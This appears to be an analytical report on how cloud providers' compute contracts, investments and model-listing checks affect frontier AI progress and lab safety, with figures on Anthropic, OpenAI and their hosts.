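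A cloud company like Oracle can speed up frontier AI without competing to build the best model itself. The size of the effect depends on how much progress relies on additional compute, and on whether the labs could have found that compute elsewhere. On current estimates, halving the growth of compute would slow frontier progress by between a fifth and a half. The hyperscalers are responsible for only part of compute's effect on progress, because labs now have other ways to pay for data centers.

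### How a host's spending reaches a lab

A lab usually starts by signing a contract that reserves computing capacity for several years. The host uses the contract to raise money, buys chips, and builds or leases data centers for them. Oracle, for example, sold stock and bonds in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that, with financing from its suppliers, Oracle considers itself fully funded to deliver OpenAI's order. Once the machines are running, the lab divides them among training, experiments and serving customers, whose payments help fund the next contract.

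These are the main contracts between the two labs and the four hosts:

| Lab | Host | Size and term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion beyond earlier purchases, agreed in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion over about five years |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, agreed in November 2025, plus $100 billion over eight years, agreed in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts |
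| Anthropic | Google | About $115 billion for cloud services, plus about $161 billion in five-year leases of Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion |

The size of the Oracle order comes from Sina's *OpenAI与甲骨文达成3000亿美元算力交易* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The Google figures come from Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public.

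Counts of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, of which $417 billion is for deals that begin in 2026 or 2027. Parekh's total is about $800 billion. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the count includes chip leases, which *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treats separately from cloud contracts.

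Spending so far suggests that the hosts have not yet delivered most of this capacity. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take 24 years to spend $542 billion. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if all of that went to Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, it would equal 7 percent of the value of the contracts in the table.

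OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depends on rapid growth. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. At that rate, OpenAI would take about 15 years to spend $250 billion.

Suppliers often help labs pay for compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that when Anthropic signed for 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, Amazon invested $5 billion and took an option to invest up to $20 billion more. When Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Forlini also lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

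### How labs divide their compute

Anthropic spends more on compute for training and research than for serving customers. Epoch AI uses figures from The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

Research's share of compute spending seems to have grown in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's total for the first half of the year. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion over the same period, which would leave about 73 percent for everything else. Some of that may have gone to serving free users rather than to research. Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than the reported total, so it probably includes other costs, such as staff.

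Epoch AI studied OpenAI and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the training runs that produced finished models took a small share of research compute at all three. Frontier labs have many directions to explore and need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Labs further behind can learn from the leaders' results and skip much of that experimentation.

Inference and research may also be getting harder to separate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using its AI to help build better AI. If that works, inference becomes part of the research budget, because a lab has to run its current models to develop the next one.

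Much of the buildout doesn't reach the frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest ran other products and served other customers, so much less than the full amount of a hyperscaler's capital spending goes to frontier research.

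### How much comes from compute and how much from better methods

The leading labs are increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so a lab could serve more customers without taking as many machines from research.

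Labs also find ways to get more out of each chip. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) measures this by comparing models across many tests. Most tests become too easy within months or years, so old and new models are rarely scored on the same ones. The researchers used the tests that models had in common to place every test's difficulty and every model's capability on a single scale. They then combined the capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

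Other estimates are very different. A 2024 paper, also led by Ho, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found a gain of about threefold a year from pre-training alone, the first and longest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and it includes improvements made after pre-training. Many of those models came from labs catching up with others, which can copy methods the leader had to discover. MIRI's estimate is therefore a better guide to how quickly a capability spreads than to how quickly the frontier moves.

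In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Data centers may still matter, since Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims can both be true if labs use most of their compute to find better algorithms rather than to train ever larger models.

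### Why the two are hard to separate

Compute and methods have improved together for years, so their effects are hard to tell apart. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that compute grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, as did the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A steady trend in capability would look the same whether it came mostly from compute or from some other steady improvement.

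In one model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms because labs need machines to test ideas, so slower growth in compute slows progress from both hardware and algorithms. But the model assumes that software progress can't keep accelerating without more hardware, which rules out one of the most disputed possibilities.

Some improvements in method are also worth more to a lab with more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer's advantage grows as models get bigger. A lab with thousands of chips therefore gained a lot from a switch that would have helped a lab with only a few chips very little. It isn't obvious how much of that gain to credit to the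 new design rather than the chips.

The same problem comes up with individual models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers why capability seemed to jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The model costs about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests that it is about five times larger and that the jump came from more compute. AI might also have made Anthropic's researchers more productive, though Todd doubts this was the cause. Outsiders can't easily tell from test scores alone which explanation is right.

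Some labs have far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute, which is some evidence that better methods can make up for having less. But labs that follow the leaders benefit from experiments the leaders have already run. If every lab had DeepSeek's budget, there would be fewer results to learn from, and the field would probably move more slowly.

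### What slower growth in compute would do

Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does, and better methods make each unit of compute six times as effective every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. The lab's "effective compute" then grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. If its compute only doubled each year, its effective compute would grow 12-fold.

Researchers usually find that multiplying compute by the same factor brings a similar step up in capability each time, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of compute growth. The logarithm of 12 is 78 percent of the logarithm of 24, so with 12-fold growth instead of 24-fold, progress would continue at 78 percent of its former pace rather than half. Improvements that used to take 12 months would take a little over 15.

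This assumes that methods would improve just as fast with fewer machines for experiments. If those improvements depend entirely on compute, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold halves it on a log scale, and efficiency growth halves on the same scale, from 6-fold to about 2.4-fold. An intermediate case assumes that half of the efficiency gains depend on compute.

| How much of the efficiency gain depends on compute | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Pace of progress | Time for 12 months' progress |
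|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 12× | 78% | 15 months |
| Half | 3.8× | 7.7× | 64% | 19 months |
| All | 2.4× | 4.9× | 50% | 24 months |

This dependence matters more than the disputed size of the efficiency gain. If methods improve independently of compute, replacing the sixfold gain with the 2024 estimate of threefold lowers the first result from 78 to 72 percent, and using MIRI's highest figure raises it to 87 percent. Both results are still well above the 50 percent in the last row.

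The truth is probably between the first and last rows. Labs wouldn't spend so much on experiments if they did little to improve the labs' methods. But researchers could choose their experiments more carefully if compute were scarcer, and some good ideas need only small tests.

The calculation is also weak because the fourfold figure covers all of Anthropic's computing spending, including inference. Kaplan's remarks suggest that the compute used for each finished model has grown more slowly than outsiders thought. If so, more of the benefit of extra machines comes through experiments, which makes the lower rows more relevant.

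### Would the labs have raised the money elsewhere?

Anthropic's recent financing suggests that a lab can now raise large sums from outside the hyperscalers. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion in loans for the project. Lenders arranged many of these loans before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

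About $34.5 billion of this was for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go toward repaying the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

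The interest rates give a rough idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on the $24 billion that Broadcom backs, which is the largest part of the debt, and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion that it doesn't back. At 8.5 percent, the backed loans would cost Anthropic's side about $660 million more a year. That is probably an overestimate of the promise's value, because the lenders without Broadcom's backing are also last in line for repayment. Even $660 million a year is small next to the $8.9 billion that Anthropic's compute cost in half a year.

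A second set of loans, worth about $15.2 billion, is paying for data centers at five sites. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for the leading labs today, but the case is weaker evidence about whether labs could finance compute without hyperscalers, because one of the two backers is Google, itself a host. Lenders put up only $4.5 billion without a supplier's promise, and there is no way to know how much more they would have lent at 8.5 percent. 董 reports in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦* that Anthropic sought Google's backing for its own data center leases because it lacked the finances and credit rating for such large projects.

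Chip makers can also back data centers. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on a planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, and Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia will support the financing for the first 5 gigawatts. In return, Nvidia becomes the site's exclusive chip supplier, an arrangement that doesn't require any of the four hosts.

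The labs are also much richer than they were. Parekh reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The hyperscalers' money therefore probably mattered more when labs had little revenue than it does now.

Even with enough money, a lab starting from nothing would have to wait for the sites, power connections and experienced staff that hosts already have. Anthropic only began signing leases for Anthropic Direct, its program to set up its own data centers, around the end of September 2026. 董 expects the capacity that Anthropic leases for itself to stay far below what it has ordered from cloud companies for the foreseeable future. Nadella has said it makes sense that Anthropic and OpenAI will build their own data centers over time,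 so Microsoft seems to expect the labs to become less dependent on cloud companies.

Without the hyperscalers, a lab's compute might have grown threefold a year instead of fourfold. This is a guess, but it allows for both the new lenders and the delays. At that rate, by the earlier calculation, progress would run at 79 to 91 percent of its present pace, depending on how much the efficiency gains rely on compute. Progress that now takes a year would take one to three months longer.

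### Do more hosts mean more compute?

Several hosts compete for Anthropic's business, so it can add capacity faster than any one of them could supply it. It signed deals for 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), which cites a count by The Information. Some were with companies other than hyperscalers. Anthropic will pay the neocloud Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026). It has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, whose AI division is a rival lab.

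Some of this is new supply. Developers in different regions can connect sites to the power grid at the same time, which is one reason Anthropic and Fluidstack work with several of them. Anthropic has also spent years on software that sends each job to a suitable chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, which makes it less vulnerable to a shortage of any one kind. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports another large order.

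The rest only changes how compute is divided, because the hosts are bidding for the same sites and parts. A lab can still grow quickly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. An Epoch AI projection, which clawdbytes (2026) summarizes, assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would double in less than three years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total, and the speed of the buildout would matter more to them than it does now.

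A compute shortage also gives hosts power over which lab gets ahead. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over its orders. If Google kept more TPUs for Gemini, for instance, Anthropic would slow down and Google DeepMind might speed up, but the frontier as a whole would advance at about the same pace.

A glut of computing capacity would lower prices, but its effect on progress would depend on the cause. If the hosts had simply built too much, they would rent out idle machines cheaply, and labs could run more experiments for the same money. Labs with smaller spending commitments than Anthropic's would benefit most, because Anthropic would still owe much of what it had promised at the old prices.

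If the glut came from customers using less AI, labs would lose revenue just as computing got cheaper. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage with little or no notice, while its own contracts last up to 20 years. Investors have started to worry about this, and shares of the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30 percent in October 2026. If usage did fall, hosts would probably cut back on new data centers, but the chips already installed would keep running for years. Research could continue on those machines even if some of the companies that paid for them failed.

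## Does investing in several labs give a cloud company a say over their safety?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own parts of the labs whose models they host, but their shares give them almost no formal power over how a lab trains, tests or releases a model. They have more influence through the money, chips and customers they supply, and through personal contact with the labs' leaders. The labs also have influence over the cloud companies, because a large part of the companies' future revenue depends on the labs' growth.

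### What each investor holds

To list its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, Anthropic had to publish details about its investors. The Amazon and Google figures below come from its final prospectus, the document that describes a share sale to buyers, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. OpenAI has published much less about its investors.

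| Investor and lab | Money | Share held | Votes and board | Other known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13 billion committed by 2025 | About 27% in October 2025 | No seat; gave up its observer in July 2024 | License to models and products through 2032 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, plus part of a November 2026 share sale | Not published | No known seat | None known |
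| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6% | No vote or seat | Can convert loans into shares, within a limit |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | At most about 6% | No known seat | None known |
| Google in Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4% | No vote, seat or observer | None known |

None of the five holdings is publicly known to come with a veto, and neither the investors nor the labs have published a full list of information rights. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI has probably shrunk since OpenAI sold new shares in 2026. The figure for Amazon's stake in OpenAI assumes that Amazon pays the full $50 billion at the $852 billion valuation The Next Web reported.

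Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for Anthropic shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but it can convert only while it owns no more than 12 percent. Amazon's 14.6 percent stake exceeds that limit, probably only because the two figures use different share counts. At the $83 offer price, Amazon's shares were worth $161 billion, less than 11 percent of Anthropic's reported $1.5 trillion valuation. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives Google's ownership cap as 14.99 percent.

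Investors have a legal reason to avoid voting rights. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* explains that non-voting shares have historically kept such investments outside formal merger review. A cloud company that asked for a vote on safety might have to defend its whole investment to a competition authority.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained consultation rights, some control rights and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff were concerned with competition, not safety, and worried that labs would find it hard to switch cloud providers.

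Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft could influence the policies of the AI labs they had invested in. In September 2024, it cleared Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's UK business was too small to qualify for review. That November, it decided that Google did not have "material influence", the lowest level of control in UK merger law, over Anthropic. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but not outright control. Amazon and Google have put most of their money into Anthropic since those three decisions.

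### Votes

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as the shares the public can buy but no vote unless the law requires one. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

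Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in fields such as AI safety and national security who have no financial stake in the company. The trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an outside safety overseer, and its design keeps investors out. Mowshowitz doubts it will do much for safety. He calls it a good governance body rather than a safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

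Amazon's Class N shares have no vote while Amazon holds them, but they would become ordinary voting shares if Amazon sold them to an unaffiliated buyer.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board. Owning stakes in several labs probably makes it harder for a cloud company to get a board seat, because US antitrust law limits a company's ability to place people on the boards of two competitors. A lab would also hesitate to show its plans to a director appointed by a company that invests in a rival.

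### What became of the AGI clause

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's commercial rights by determining that the lab had achieved AGI. This term limited Microsoft and gave it no say over safety. The October 2025 agreement, which added the expert panel, also extended Microsoft's license to cover models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the companies did not specify.

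The April 2026 amendment removed the clause. The Next Web argues that the clause had become "a governance liability rather than a practical safeguard". In principle, it could have kept OpenAI's most powerful system from Microsoft, which had a strong commercial interest in selling it. Microsoft now keeps its license whatever OpenAI builds, but the published terms give it no power to delay OpenAI's releases.

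### New money

An investor has the most leverage before it hands over the money. Google pledged up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the contracts that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Amazon's further funding depends on how much computing capacity is involved.

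The known conditions reward growth, so if Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, it could miss a revenue target and lose some of Google's money. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, including the targets, so the public versions don't show whether there is also a safety condition.

This leverage has weakened as Anthropic has become richer. The $131.7 billion it held in June and the $81.3 billion from its share offering add up to about seven times the amount Google has tied to milestones. Amazon still had $15 billion to provide in July. *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes that facility as expiring 30 months after a "liquidity event", which presumably includes the listing. OpenAI may be easier to pressure, because in the spring it expected to use up $25 billion in cash during 2026.

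A company that invests in several labs can more believably threaten to withhold money from one, since it can put the money elsewhere. But labs also have several investors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies took part in the $26 billion private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing.

### Compute

Anthropic has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). These figures are higher than some earlier counts because Anthropic amended its filing. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, also reports $161.2 billion in chip leases through Broadcom and up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX.

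Amazon accounts for about 20 percent of these five commitments. Google directly accounts for about 22 percent, but Broadcom's leases are for chips that Google designed, so about half the total depends on Google's technology. Anthropic could therefore refuse a demand from Amazon more easily than one from Google. But it would struggle to replace a fifth of its capacity quickly while chips are scarce, even with software that can move work between different makers' chips.

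Amazon would lose money too if it withheld chips, because Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity. Amazon could probably limit that loss by selling the capacity to OpenAI, the other lab it has invested in. Garman, the head of AWS, said in April that OpenAI would "gladly take more capacity". However, Amazon's contracts may prevent it from taking chips away from Anthropic, and its strongest threat would be to refuse Anthropic's next order rather than break the current one.

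Anthropic sees a commercial danger in the same power. It warns that suppliers may put first their own needs or those of "competitors in which they have invested". If Amazon demanded a safety delay and then gave OpenAI the chips left idle by it, Anthropic would have good reason to question Amazon's motives.

### Distribution

Sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48 percent a year earlier (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)). In 2023 the share was 11 percent. Together the clouds could seriously harm Anthropic, but three companies share those sales, and a customer who loses access to Claude on one cloud can buy it on another or directly from Anthropic.

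A cloud company that sells several labs' models should have more leverage over each lab, because it can offer customers a replacement. MBI Deep Dives' *Microsoft FY 3Q'26* suggests, however, that few customers are ready to switch. Microsoft said in the spring that over 10,000 Foundry customers had used more than one model, and it had earlier put the total number of customers at 80,000. These counts are from different quarters, but they imply that almost 90 percent of customers had used only one model. The same article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he no longer sees a model and the software around it as entirely separable. If he is right, labs will become harder to replace, and a host's threat to replace one will be less convincing.

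### Private persuasion

In November 2023, Microsoft helped reverse a decision by OpenAI's board, although it had no vote on the board. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft had the money, the chips and a license to OpenAI's technology, so staff had reason to believe they could continue their work there.

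Microsoft used that influence to keep its partner stable, not to demand a safety measure. It also had only one major lab to protect at the time. An investor in several labs could better tolerate one of them collapsing. It would be less desperate to intervene, but that lab could also ignore it more easily.

A host with several labs can also test their models for the same weakness and ask the lab whose model did worse why its rival did better. In June 2026, Amazon reported a flaw in Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, then raised it with US officials. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the episode to Amazon's own testing and a phone call, not to any right it had as a shareholder.

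But labs have reason to distrust such advice. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Lina Khan, who opened the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry when she led the agency, said in November that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

### Has an investor ever demanded a safety measure?

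There is no publicly documented case of Amazon, Google or Microsoft using a contract right to make OpenAI or Anthropic adopt a safety measure. A company could have made such a demand privately, and the contracts' missing passages could contain rights that outsiders don't know about. But a company whose demand succeeded would have had some reason to publicize it.

The closest thing to a formal right to a say over safety was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI committee that reviewed powerful models before release. In the best-known dispute about the board, reported by the New York Times in June 2024, a former OpenAI employee claimed that Microsoft, the investor, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests without prior review.

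### How much the clouds depend on the labs

Cloud companies report their backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay in future. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of it at three of the four hosts:

| Host | Backlog | Labs counted | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625 billion, December 2025 | OpenAI | About 45% |
| Oracle | $523 billion, November 2025 | OpenAI | About 57% |
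| Amazon | About $474 billion, spring 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | About 52% |

Microsoft published its own percentage. The Oracle figure is OpenAI's $300 billion order divided by Oracle's backlog. The Amazon figure is the least certain. It starts from the $364 billion backlog given in Belcourt's automated summary of Amazon's earnings call and adds Anthropic's $110 billion. It also assumes that the $364 billion already included all of OpenAI's $138 billion.

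A safety dispute that slowed OpenAI down would quickly hurt Microsoft's own results, because Microsoft earns a lot from OpenAI. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. For the whole year to June, the figure was $24.1 billion, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

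Anthropic's payments matter less to its hosts, all three of which could afford to lose them. Cape Fear Advisors spreads each commitment over its term and calculates that the yearly payments equal 1.5 percent of total revenue at Amazon, 2.1 percent at Microsoft and 4.1 percent at Google's parent, Alphabet.

Amazon has much more at risk in its shares and notes, which it valued at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A 10 percent fall would cost it about $24 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's minimum payments for two years. Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, and Alphabet has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its private stake. These gains give both companies a reason to dislike anything that slows Anthropic's growth, and also to fear a scandal that would bring down the share price.

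### Would an owner of several labs want a safer race?

An investor with shares in two rivals doesn't gain much when one takes business from the other. Some economists think such "common ownership" weakens competition, which could reduce the pressure on AI labs to cut precautions. The opposing view is that an investor in every lab wants all of them to grow.

Amazon's incentives depend on what happens. In the example below, it owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and 5.9 percent of OpenAI. The sums are invented, and the example leaves out Amazon's notes and computing contracts.

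| Event | Amazon's change in Anthropic | Amazon's change in OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays a model and $10 billion of its value moves to OpenAI | −$1.46 billion | +$0.59 billion | −$0.87 billion |
| OpenAI delays a model and $10 billion of its value moves to Anthropic | +$1.46 billion | −$0.59 billion | +$0.87 billion |
| An accident at either lab costs each lab $10 billion | −$1.46 billion | −$0.59 billion | −$2.05 billion |

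Amazon would lose money from a delay at Anthropic, though less than if it didn't also own part of OpenAI. It would profit from a delay at OpenAI, so it would have a financial reason to be stricter with OpenAI than with Anthropic. Microsoft probably has the opposite incentive, because its stake in OpenAI is much larger than its stake in Anthropic.

The last row contains the best argument for the hopeful view. If an accident at one lab led governments to restrict all labs, an investor in two of them would lose more than an investor in only one. The investor in two should therefore be willing to pay more to prevent accidents, and it would welcome a safety rule that applied equally to every lab. But if the rule slowed the whole industry, that investor would lose money on all its shares and sell less computing.

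Research on other industries is mixed on whether companies compete less when they share owners. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that common ownership had raised US airline fares by 3 to 7 percent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reexamined the data and found that the effect came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned or controlled the airlines.

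Even if the airline result holds, it may not carry over to AI labs. Large investment funds can vote their airline shares and question the managers, whereas Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) separates a financial interest in a rival from control over it. An investor with only a financial interest has a reason to compete less hard with the rival, but the rival's managers have no new reason to change what they do.

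By that logic, Amazon's stake should affect how it treats Claude rather than how Anthropic handles safety. Even the effect on Claude may be small, because Amazon keeps all the profit it earns when a customer switches from Claude to one of its own Nova models, but bears less than 15 cents of each dollar Anthropic loses. The stake would discourage Amazon from competing only if Anthropic lost almost seven dollars for every dollar Amazon gained.

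## What do clouds check before they list a model?

A host can refuse to list a model whether or not it owns shares in the lab. Microsoft runs safety tests on the models it sells as its own service and publishes some of the results. But it has kept selling Grok models that its tests found less safe than the rest, and it hasn't tested most of its catalog. Amazon, Google and Oracle appear to publish less about what they check.

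### From a lab's release to a catalog entry

To list a closed model, a cloud company first signs a contract with the lab, but it can usually just download the weights of an open-weight model. It then sets the model up on its machines, runs whatever checks it has chosen, and writes a model card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and license.

Microsoft first checks models for computer security threats. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* describes scans for malicious code in the model's files, backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and tampering. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) limits these scans to "key AI models" and advises customers to treat any model like a third-party software library. The scans look for threats to the customer's own systems, so a model that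 explains how to make a weapon can still pass.

Microsoft's safety tests cover only the models it sells directly, which it labels "Direct from Azure". Its documentation says that all others, including Anthropic's and the open models from Hugging Face, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The tests therefore cover Grok but not Claude. The label identifies who sells and supports a model, but does not mean that the model is safer. Microsoft says it picks models with this label for their "market-differentiated capabilities".

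The catalog is far too big for Microsoft to test everything in it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. It also says Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Even if every operation had targeted a different entry among the catalog's 11,251, the red team would have covered about 1 percent.

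A host might not need to test every model, though. If misuse is concentrated in a few popular models, testing those carefully could prevent a lot of it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, studied which open video models people use to make sexual content. Two model families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, made up 86 percent of the model search hits in three Reddit communities for such content, compared with 40 percent in three general ones. Search hits are only a rough guide to use, and the study looked at sites such as Civitai rather than the clouds.

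When Microsoft runs a language model and charges by the token, it turns on a filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default. According to Microsoft, customers can switch the filter off, and it doesn't apply if they call the model through certain other interfaces. Customers remain responsible for obeying the law, choosing a suitable model and adding their own safeguards.

Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety tests too, and offers a tool for this. The tool uses one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to attack the customer's application and another to rate the answers. Microsoft compared the tool's ratings with people's ratings of English examples and found good agreement on sexual content and self-harm, but less on violence and hate. A customer serving people in other languages would learn less from this comparison.

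AWS's card for each Bedrock model, such as *Grok 4.6*, lists the model's launch date, license and technical limits. AWS has also tested at least one outside model closely. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS's red team worked with Anthropic to improve the protections on Claude Fable 5 before the model returned to Bedrock. AWS doesn't appear to have published a standard test that every lab's model must pass.

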